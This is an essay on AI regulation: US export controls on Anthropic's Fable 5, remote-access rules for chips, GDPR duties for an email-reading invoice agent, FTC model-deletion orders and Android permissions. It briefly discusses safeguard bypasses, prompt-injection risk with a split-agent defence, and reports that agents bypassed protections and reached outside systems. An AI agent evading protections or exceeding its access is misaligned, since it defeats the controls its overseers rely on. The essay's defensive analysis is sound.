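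The order also seems unlikely to have kept a dangerous capability out of foreign hands. Anthropic tested weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. Anthropic benefits from this finding, but Commerce didn't publish competing evidence with its letter. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the capability was unique to one developer and whether Commerce had evaluated other models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

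BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter reflected the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the safeguards in place when the government shut the model down and the new ones, and considered both extraordinarily strong.

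Part of the problem was the lack of an agreed standard for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure.

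The measures that brought Fable 5 back concerned its deployment. Anthropic describes a new classifier around the model and closer cooperation with the government, but doesn't mention retraining the model. Like the output filters that IMDA classes as guardrails, the classifier can make mistakes. But it can block a dangerous request from an American and allow a harmless one from a Canadian, which the licence requirement couldn't do.

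The government can also use a private letter to target a company for political reasons. The administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that this led some people to suspect the government was singling the company out. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said an is-informed letter doesn't need their approval.

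An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler warned the committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer doesn't take part, which makes the system much less voluntary.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Either ground is enough only if Anthropic exports something when it gives a foreign person access to the model.

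Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access probably isn't an export. A user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, source code or design. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology isn't a "release", because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in late June 2026.

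The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of a model, access could amount to a slow release of the model.

The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes recover source code from it. It would be strange to treat a model's answers more strictly, since they reveal even less about how the model works. The comparison is strongest for foreign nationals inside the United States, because the exclusion applies to deemed exports.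 For users abroad, the government would still have to explain how sending a text answer exports the model.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility, which the essay also discusses, that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. That could justify a licence requirement for detailed instructions on building missile parts, but not an order that stops a foreign accountant from asking Fable 5 about a spreadsheet.

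Commerce's claim to control the model itself was also new. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't name one. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation concerns specific countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

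Commerce's procedure is open to challenge too. The members of Congress cited a part of the Act that requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one.

The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. Employees who work directly with the weights have access to the complete model, and the essay accepts that giving a foreign national such access is probably a release. If so, Commerce may have authority over the weights inside Anthropic's offices but not over the answers its customers receive.

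Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary entry on its control list, with technical parameters that apply to every developer. Companies would then know in advance which models need a licence. But BIS would have to choose those parameters, and training compute has already proved a poor measure of what a model can do.

### A lawsuit and a bill

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in San Jose, took the dispute to court on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to the models. The company makes document-drafting and case-management software for lawyers. In its complaint, quoted in 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026), Legion called the harm immediate, irreparable and a threat to its existence. It argued that it couldn't make up the lost time later because AI develops so quickly.

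Legion claims a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argues that the government exceeded its statutory powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also invokes a law that protects "informational materials" from some economic sanctions. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked the court to cancel the order. Anthropic isn't a party to the case. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court may decide there is nothing left to rule on. No ruling had emerged by early December.

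Congress could settle much of the question by passing the *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, including through a cloud service, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would cover a Chinese company that rents controlled chips in Malaysia and, if a model counts as a controlled item, a foreign user who sends the model a prompt.

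The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House in January that under current law, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Five months later, Commerce acted as though it already had the power Lawler wanted to give it. His remark helps Legion only somewhat, because the debate was mainly about rented chips and courts don't have to accept one legislator's reading of an older law.

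The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still lists it as waiting in the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip-export measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Congress passes the defence bill every year, so it would also be the quickest way to enact the Remote Access Security Act.

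### Smuggled chips and copied weights

Smugglers still get chips to forbidden buyers, even though chips are physical objects and should be easier to control than weights. Miller & Chevalier's review of enforcement describes front companies, false statements about who will use the goods, and ownership structures that hide the real recipient. In November, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Reliable figures on smuggling are hard to get because an exporter usually can't tell where a chip is once it has left the buyer's warehouse.

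The proposed Chip Security Act would try to fix this. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that would require exported chips to have a security mechanism for detecting illegal diversion within a year of the Act becoming law. One option is to measure how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip limits how far away the chip can be:

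```
maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2
2 ms round trip:   200 × 2 ÷ 2 = 200 km
```

A location check can show that a chip isn't in China, for example if the chip responds to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds. The Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead, but Rehman objects that a buyer who knows when the inspectors are coming can move incriminating items before they arrive. Location checks avoid this problem, but they can't show who is using the chip over the internet.

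Weights are far easier to move than chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, or someone could send it over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours:

```
8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds
```

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. Customs officers can inspect a crate of servers but won't see an encrypted file cross the border. Export controls on weights therefore rely heavily on the security of whoever stores them, and a leak is very hard to reverse. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June because customers had access to the model but not its weights.

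### What the seller knows about the buyer

A foreign company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them in someone else's data centre. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a June bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further with the November rule. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

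The new rule is an end-use control. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The licence requirement applies to the export or transfer of the chips, so the rule mostly avoids the question in the Fable 5 dispute of whether remote access is itself an export.

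BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. If they ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they would take about a year to train a model at the EU's 10^25 threshold:

```
12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips
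760 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second
10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or just over a year
```

The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that operate as a linked system, so a customer could rent 700 chips in each of five unconnected data centres without reaching the limit. This wouldn't help much with training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but it would work well for running thousands of separate agents. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops, so a data centre's operator has to know what its customers are computing as well as who they are.

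A data centre's owner or operator may also need a licence if the data centre later starts selling significant computing power to a Chinese company, even if it originally bought the chips for something else. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving them. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of past arrangements could be challenged.

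Under end-use rules, sellers could benefit from not asking questions, so BIS also penalises those that ignore warning signs. One recent case involved Cadence Design Systems, a US company that sells chip-design software. One of its customers was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on BIS's Entity List of restricted organisations. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" this. Cadence's legal team eventually noticed the connection and worked to drop the customer, but the company then exported to another organisation associated with that customer. In July 2025, Cadence admitted to 61 violations, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and agreed to combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

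Even honest sellers can find the ownership rules confusing. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is in China, wherever the buyer itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that for the previous 18 months, Chinese companies might have been able to buy chips through foreign subsidiaries without a licence. Trump administration officials disputed that this gap had existed.

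A chip maker selling thousands of processors to a data centre has time to investigate the buyer and can use the contract to require information. On 12 June, Anthropic had neither the time nor such a contract for the users of Fable 5. But a chip maker's investigation is only useful if somebody checks it, and BIS, which has limited staff to do so, has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million.

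## Data protection law: limits on use and orders against models

Data protection law controls what organisations may do with information about people. In the EU the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and the UK kept its own version after Brexit. Most of the GDPR effectively regulates what agents are permitted to do, because it limits what data a deployer may let software read and what the software may do with it. Regulators can also act against the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models built on unlawfully obtained data, and European regulators believe they can do the same.

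### What the GDPR requires of an agent that reads email

Suppose the company with the invoice agent connects it to the finance manager's mailbox to collect invoices as they arrive. The mailbox holds 40,000 messages, of which 1,200 are invoices. The rest include salary queries, sick notes and a dispute over a promotion. The company is the "controller", the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, so it is responsible for what the agent does with all 40,000 messages. Four of the GDPR's rules matter most here.

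Purpose limitation means the company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and can't later use it in ways incompatible with them. Paying suppliers is a specific purpose. Checking invoices for fraud is probably compatible with it, but ranking staff by how quickly they answer email probably isn't. To judge compatibility, the company has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, what the people concerned would expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect them, and what safeguards exist.

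Data minimisation restricts the company to data necessary for the purpose, and the agent needs only 3% of the mailbox. In Mondaq's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI*, the law firm Lewis Silkin treats this principle as a form of least privilege.

Protection by design and by default requires the company to build such limits into the system and make the narrow setting the default. If the agent's set-up screen preselects the whole mailbox and the company accepts that setting, the company is probably in breach. The software maker may not be, because this duty binds controllers and the GDPR only encourages makers to help.

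The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. The UK relaxed this rule in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most solely automated decisions as long as those safeguards are in place.

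Paying a freelancer's €600 invoice on time is unlikely to count as a significant decision, but rejecting a €6,000 invoice as fraudulent might if the freelancer depends on the money. The invoice agent's manifest requires human approval for large payments but not for refusals, so it protects the company's money better than it protects the freelancer.

A permission that respects minimisation could look like this:

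```
{ "tool": "mailbox", "operation": "read",
  "folder": "supplier-invoices",
  "received_within_days": 90,
  "keep_in_memory": false }
```

This may be hard to enforce. Gmail's standard read-only permission, for example, covers the whole mailbox, so the folder limit would exist only in the agent's software. The company could get a firmer limit by asking suppliers to write to a separate address and connecting the agent only to that mailbox.

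Purpose limitation is even harder to enforce in software. The agent uses the same "read" operation whether it is paying an invoice or assessing an employee, and an access log records which message it opened but not why. Compliance mostly depends on what the company does with the result, whereas minimisation can be specified in a manifest.

The GDPR also does little to limit the agent's other powers. It wouldn't set the €10,000 payment cap, and it doesn't protect a corporate supplier's bank details, because they aren't information about a person.

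### The Spanish authority's advice

In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, 71 pages of guidance that concentrates on how organisations use agents and leaves out how developers build language models. The recommended measures include catalogues and whitelists of the services an agent may call, checks on the inputs it gives to each tool, human supervision of the tools with the greatest potential impact, and a hard limit on the number of steps. An engineer could put nearly all of these in a permission manifest.

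On 27 October the AEPD followed this with ten recommendations for individuals (Hennis, 2026, *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*). It advised users to give agents read-only access where possible, and to limit that access to particular folders or calendars. It also advised them to switch on confirmation for sending, sharing, deleting, paying and accepting terms, and to avoid the "always allow" option.

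The AEPD also advises against tasks that combine reading untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to act, because no measure completely removes the risk of prompt injection. The invoice agent combines all three once it has access to the mailbox. The company could split it into two agents, one that reads the mailbox and passes on only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, and another that pays without seeing any emails. A forged amount could still get through, but a hidden instruction could not, because the fields would accept only digits.

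Another of the ten recommendations concerns people whose messages are in the user's mailbox but who never agreed to let an AI system read them. The AEPD considers that the user's authorisation doesn't cover their data, so the finance manager can't waive the rights of the employee who sent the sick note.

### What UK regulators have asked and said

On 8 October 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) confirmed it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), some agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. The ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". The enquiries cover incidents that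 the EU AI Act may not, but the ICO can act only where personal data was involved.

The same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence, which ran until 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, explains that the call creates no duties. But the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when enforcing the law.

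In a second article, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts the ICO's requests under its six themes:

| Theme | Requests | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | Summaries of what an agent did and with whose data |
| Data security | 5 | Tamper-evident logs that record which agent acted |
| Accountability | 5 | What developers should tell deployers about their legal roles |
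| Automated decisions | 5 | How logs help when a decision has several stages |
| Lawful processing | 4 | How companies justify training the models that direct other agents |
| Fairness and purpose limitation | 3 | Real assessments of whether a new purpose is compatible |

Only the example under lawful processing is about training. The ICO makes the fewest requests under the theme that includes purpose limitation, which is unfortunate because open-ended agents strain that principle most. Lewis Silkin warns companies not to define a purpose broadly just because the agent could do many things. A purpose such as "office assistance" would rule out almost nothing. The ICO did ask for examples of compatibility assessments, which companies rarely publish, so good ones would help.

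In January, the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* had set out some early expectations for organisations whose agents make decisions about people. These organisations would need to tell those people about the automation, let them contest the result, and make sure that humans can intervene meaningfully. On 13 November, the ICO's report on advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

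On 30 October the ICO issued a joint statement with the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The four work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) outlines how existing law applies to personal agents, which act for a consumer. On 16 November the four regulators sent ministers a joint letter with their expectations of firms that sell such agents (DRCF, 2026).

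Personal agents fit awkwardly into data protection law. The GDPR doesn't apply to someone who uses data for purely personal or household purposes, so a person whose agent sorts the family's email has no duties under it, but the company that provides the agent does.

### Orders to delete a model

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The FTC can act when a company deceives its customers, treats them unfairly, or collects children's data without their parents' consent. In several such cases, it has required the company to delete the data and the models it built with that data.

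| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | It trained face recognition on photos that people had stored in its app, and kept photos from closed accounts | Models and algorithms it developed with users' photos or videos | Consent before using people's face data; no fine |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Its Kurbo app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | Models and algorithms derived from that data | $1.5 million penalty |
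| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its stores' face recognition wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | Customers' images, and models and algorithms derived from them | Five-year ban on face recognition for surveillance; no fine |

If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have profited from the violation by keeping the valuable model it had made from them. A fine removes that benefit only if it exceeds the model's value, which a regulator can rarely estimate.

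The FTC used the remedy again against Amazon's doorbell-camera company Ring in 2023 and the antivirus company Avast in 2024. But the companies in the table all settled, so no court had to decide how far the FTC's power to order deletion goes. Everalbum, which had changed its name to Paravision by the time of the settlement, said that its latest model didn't use the app's photos, so it may have had to delete only older models.

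Rite Aid's order is the most relevant to the choice between regulating models and regulating permissions, because it covers both. It made the company delete what it had built from images of customers' faces, and banned it from using any other model for the same purpose. Without the ban, Rite Aid could have bought a replacement that a supplier had trained lawfully.

These orders are much harder to apply to large language models. The photos from Everalbum's app were a substantial part of its models' training data, whereas a language model learns from trillions of words, of which the unlawfully obtained part may be tiny. If someone asked a developer to remove 10,000 tokens of their writing from a training set of 15 trillion, or one token in 1.5 billion, retraining from scratch would take just as much computation as the original training. Developers are working on ways to remove particular data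 from a finished model, but it is difficult to show that these methods have removed everything.

The ICO consulted on this problem, and its *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* includes responses from developers and civil society groups. Developers mostly argued that retraining a model to erase someone's data would be impractical or impossible, and preferred output filters that stop the model from repeating the data. Civil society groups replied that if a developer can't respect people's rights, its model is unlawful. The developers are right that retraining is expensive, but a filter leaves the data in the model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

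### When does a model contain personal data?

The GDPR applies to holding and sharing a model if the model's weights contain personal data. Otherwise, it applies only to training and use. The Irish regulator, which supervises many large technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to settle the question. The Board, made up of the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024.

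The Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous because it consists of numbers. Regulators have to judge each model. To count as anonymous, it must pass two tests, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

1. The likelihood that someone could extract training data about a person directly from the model is insignificant.
2. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

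The Board didn't put a number on "insignificant", and whether a risk seems insignificant can depend on whether it is measured per user or across the whole service. If a model reveals a real person's phone number once in ten million answers, the risk seems negligible for a single user, but a service that gives a billion answers a day would reveal phone numbers 100 times a day. The Board expects developers to document how they selected and cleaned the training data and how well the model resists known extraction attacks. If the documents don't show that these steps worked, the regulator can find that the developer has failed to prove compliance.

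The Opinion also covers the use of a model after unlawful training. If the model contains personal data and its developer keeps using it, the unlawful training may make that use unlawful too. Another company that deploys the model should check how the developer trained it, for example whether a regulator or court has already found a violation. If the model really is anonymous, the earlier violation doesn't affect its later use, provided the deployer doesn't process other personal data unlawfully. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous.

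The Board listed fines, temporary limits and partial erasure of the training data among the possible remedies. If less drastic measures aren't enough, a regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, as long as that is proportionate. This power is the closest European equivalent to the FTC's orders.

To follow the Board's advice, the company with the invoice agent would have to ask its model supplier about training data it cannot inspect. A small firm can realistically do little more than read the supplier's documents and check for rulings against the supplier.

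### Since the Opinion

Regulators have so far preferred to negotiate with the largest developers. The ICO chose 11 of them for supervision in 2025, and on 8 October 2026 it announced that ten had made or promised changes, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). The ten are Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights, and tougher checks on safeguards. The ICO paused this work with the eleventh developer, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the Grok chatbot.

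The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK law, and it is raising the problem with the government. This response suggests that the ICO does not see deletion as a routine remedy. If the problem is industry-wide, an order against one developer looks arbitrary, and an order against all developers would take away services many people use.

The evidence that models retain personal data has grown stronger. According to Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, the ICO pointed to increasing reports that people can extract training data, which may include email signatures, passwords and the keys that programs use to log in. This connects the two kinds of rule, because an agent with no access to a mailbox could still reveal a password from its model's training data, and an attacker could use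 that password to open the mailbox.

In copyright cases, courts have reached different answers to the related question of whether a model's weights contain the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they could reproduce. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model did not store copies of the pictures used to train it. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data.

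The DRCF's regulators accept that a developer who releases an open-weight model loses control over what others do with it. The DRCF's *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* suggests licences and terms of use, but only if the developer can show that these protect people in practice. This is hard to show when anyone can download the model anonymously.

### How breaches come to light and how long cases take

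Nobody outside the company can see which messages the invoice agent opened or what the company did with them. Regulators therefore depend heavily on complaints, leaks and companies' own reports. The AEPD received 30,931 complaints in 2025, 64% more than the year before, and imposed about €48.1 million in sanctions, according to apd.cat's *A 64% increase in leak claims* (2026). That averages roughly €1,560 per complaint, though a few large fines usually make up much of such a total.

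The discovery of misuse can also depend on chance. Managers at an H&M service centre in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and up to 50 managers could read them. The practice became public in October 2019 only because a configuration error opened the notes to the whole company for a few hours. The Hamburg regulator fined H&M €35.3 million a year later. An agent with access to every mailbox could compile the same kind of notes without a manager writing them.

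The length of cases varies widely. Privacy groups complained about Google in May 2018, the French regulator fined it €50 million the following January, and France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020. Complaints made against Facebook and Instagram in the same month did not lead to fines, of €390 million, until January 2023, more than four and a half years later. A deployer could replace its agent several times in that period.

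Some fines are overturned or never collected. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT without a proper legal basis, and a court in Rome later blocked the fine. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, a US company that built a face recognition database from online photos, £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it thought the ICO lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal disagreed in 2025. France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have also fined Clearview, but it has no office in the EU, which makes those fines hard to collect.

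The maximum fine for violating the basic principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €800 million. For a small deployer, the chance that a regulator will ever look at its agent probably matters more than the maximum fine.

### Broad purposes and routine consent

A company can avoid much of purpose limitation by describing its purposes vaguely. EU regulators warned in a joint 2013 opinion that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too general. In the Google case, the French regulator imposed a fine after finding that Google had described its purposes too vaguely, ticked the box for personalised advertising in advance, and asked users to agree to everything at once.

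But when regulators reject one legal justification, companies often switch to another. Meta first argued that its contract with users allowed it to show them personalised advertising. After the 2023 fines, it switched to claiming a legitimate interest, and later that year it began asking European users to consent or pay for a version without ads. Each change needed a new legal assessment, and the advertising continued in the meantime.

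Deployers of agents are more tempted to state a vague purpose for using personal data, because they may not know in advance what data the agent will need. A purpose such as "help me with my work" covers invoices, sick notes and an argument about a promotion, all in the same mailbox. The deployer could write a separate purpose for each task and connect the mailbox only for tasks that need it, but this removes some of the convenience of a general-purpose agent.

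Consent has a different weakness, which is that people agree without reading, as they do with permission requests on phones. According to the law firm Wiggin, the DRCF suggested in March that agents could ask again during a task, through "prominent, in-journey consent renewal". This would help users who have forgotten what an agent can access, but the extra prompts could lead people to approve them automatically. Asking again is probably worth the interruption only when the agent is about to do something new, such as opening a folder for the first time.

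Consent is an especially poor legal basis in the workplace because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely, and EU regulators generally don't accept it as valid. The company would instead have to rely on its legitimate interest in paying suppliers, and explain why that requires access to anything other than invoices.

### Checking that a model is gone

An inspector who does reach the invoice agent could test its mailbox access in a few minutes. She could put a message with an unusual word in the personnel folder and ask the agent to find it. If the agent finds the message, its access is too broad. The company could widen the access again after she leaves, but she can repeat the test, and a log that the company can't alter would show the change.

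Deletion is hard to verify because a deleted model can't be tested. A company can show that it has removed the files from one place, but copies may remain in backups, on an engineer's laptop or with a customer. The FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete its models and then required a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. Lying is risky because breaking an FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation, but someone would first have to discover the lie, and former employees are probably the most likely to expose it.

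The check is harder still if a developer distils the model it was ordered to delete into a new one, then deletes the original. The new model would contain none of the old weights, but much of its ability would come from the unlawful data. The FTC's orders arguably require deleting the new model too, because they cover models and algorithms derived from the data. To prove the connection, the FTC would need the company's training records, or a pattern in the new model's answers that it could only have learned from the old one.

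## Android permissions and Google Play's rule on autonomous apps

Under the GDPR, the company with the invoice agent decides how much of the mailbox the agent can read, and a regulator may never check that decision. By contrast, an app must request the user's contacts from Android, Google's operating system for phones, which blocks the request if the app lacks permission. Android has worked this way since the first Android phones went on sale in 2008, so researchers have had far longer to study its permissions than those of AI agents.

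Google also runs Google Play, the main app store for Android outside China, and can refuse to distribute an app. In January 2026 it began applying a store rule that depends partly on whether an app makes its own decisions.

### Four layers of control

Suppose the supplier of the invoice agent releases a phone app that photographs paper invoices. Four layers of control determine what the app can do.

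1. The developer lists the permissions the app may need in a manifest. The app can't request anything that isn't on the list.
2. The operating system isolates the app from other apps' files and checks its permissions when it tries to use something protected, such as the camera.
3. The user can approve or refuse the more sensitive permissions while using the app, and has to switch on a few powerful ones in the phone's settings. Android grants low-risk permissions, including internet access, without asking.
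4. Google Play reviews apps that request certain sensitive permissions, and can reject them.

The relevant part of the manifest could look like this:

```
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.CAMERA" />
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.READ_CONTACTS" />
```

The second line would be hard to justify, because the app doesn't need contacts to photograph an invoice. The operating system would still hand over the whole address book if the user tapped "allow", because it can't determine whether the app needs it. The store can, and Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* requires sensitive permissions to be necessary for a core function that the app advertises. If the user refuses a permission, the developer has to make a reasonable effort to offer an alternative, such as typing in a phone number.

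Google has also been replacing broad permissions with narrower ones. A newer version of its *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information*, with changes effective from 28 October 2026, tells developers building for Android 17 to use a contact picker unless it can't support the app's core function. The user chooses one supplier, and the app gets no access to the other 800 people in the address book. The operating system enforces this data minimisation, unlike the folder limit on the finance manager's mailbox.

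### What the early studies found

*Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at Berkeley, was the first large test of whether developers followed least privilege. Their tool compared the permissions an app's code could use with those requested in its manifest. About a third of the 940 apps tested requested more than they needed. Most of these had only one extra permission, which suggests that developers were confused more than greedy. Google's documentation gave the permission requirements for 78 functions, but the researchers found 1,259 that checked for a permission.

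The study could show that an app never used a permission, but not whether it used the others for a good reason. An app that uploaded every contact to an advertiser would have passed, because it used the permission it asked for.

Felt and other colleagues then studied users in *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012). At the time, Android showed the full list of permissions before installation, and users had to accept all of them or go without the app. In a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25, only 17% paid attention to the list. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

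Google changed the design in 2015 so that apps ask for sensitive permissions one at a time, while people are using them. Some evidence suggests that people now think about what they approve. Cao, Xia and colleagues recorded the real decisions of 1,719 people in ten countries and regions over 30 days for *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions* (2021). Users were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they didn't expect. They refused about half as often when the app gave an explanation, which is less reassuring because a dishonest developer can also write a convincing one.

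The 2021 results suggest that an AI agent's requests for approval should also come when the user can see why they are needed.

### The limits on text messages and call logs

Google took some of these decisions away from users in 2018, when it announced that most apps on Google Play would lose access to text messages and call logs. An app now generally has to be the phone's default app for messages, calls or assistance before it can ask for this access. Developers can apply for exceptions for some other uses.

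According to Google's review of 2019, the number of apps with this access fell by 98%. That is a very large effect for a permission rule, but the figure comes from Google and counts apps with access, so it doesn't show how much fraud or snooping the rule prevented.

The rule is easy to enforce because it relies on facts that software can check. Google can scan each app's manifest for the permission when a developer uploads it, and Android records which app is the default. If the rule had allowed access "only for good purposes", Google would have had to judge the purpose of every app. However, the rule doesn't necessarily keep agents away from messages and call logs, because an AI assistant can qualify for access to both if the user makes it the default.

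More recently, Google reported that in 2024 it stopped 1.3 million apps across Google Play from getting excessive or unnecessary access to sensitive data. This figure shows how often developers ask for too much, but it doesn't include the share of excessive requests that reviewers miss, which would be more useful.

### Getting data without the permission

Denying an app a permission blocks one way of getting the data, but the app may still get it another way. Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019), in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, ran more than 88,000 apps on a modified version of Android that recorded what the apps accessed and sent over the internet. When an app sent data it had no permission to access, the researchers reverse-engineered its code to find out how, then searched the other apps for the same code.

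Some apps cooperated by having one with permission to read the phone's unique serial number save it in shared storage, where apps without permission could read it. The researchers found 13 apps doing this and 159 with code that could. Other apps used unprotected copies of the data. A gap in the system let 42 apps get a different hardware identifier, and 12,408 had code that could do the same. One app got users' past locations from the location data stored in their photographs.

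The apps caught doing this were a tiny share of the total, but the test could only detect what an app did while the app was running. The code was often part of software from advertising or analytics companies that developers had added to their apps, so some developers may not have known about it. Google closed several of the gaps in the next version of Android.

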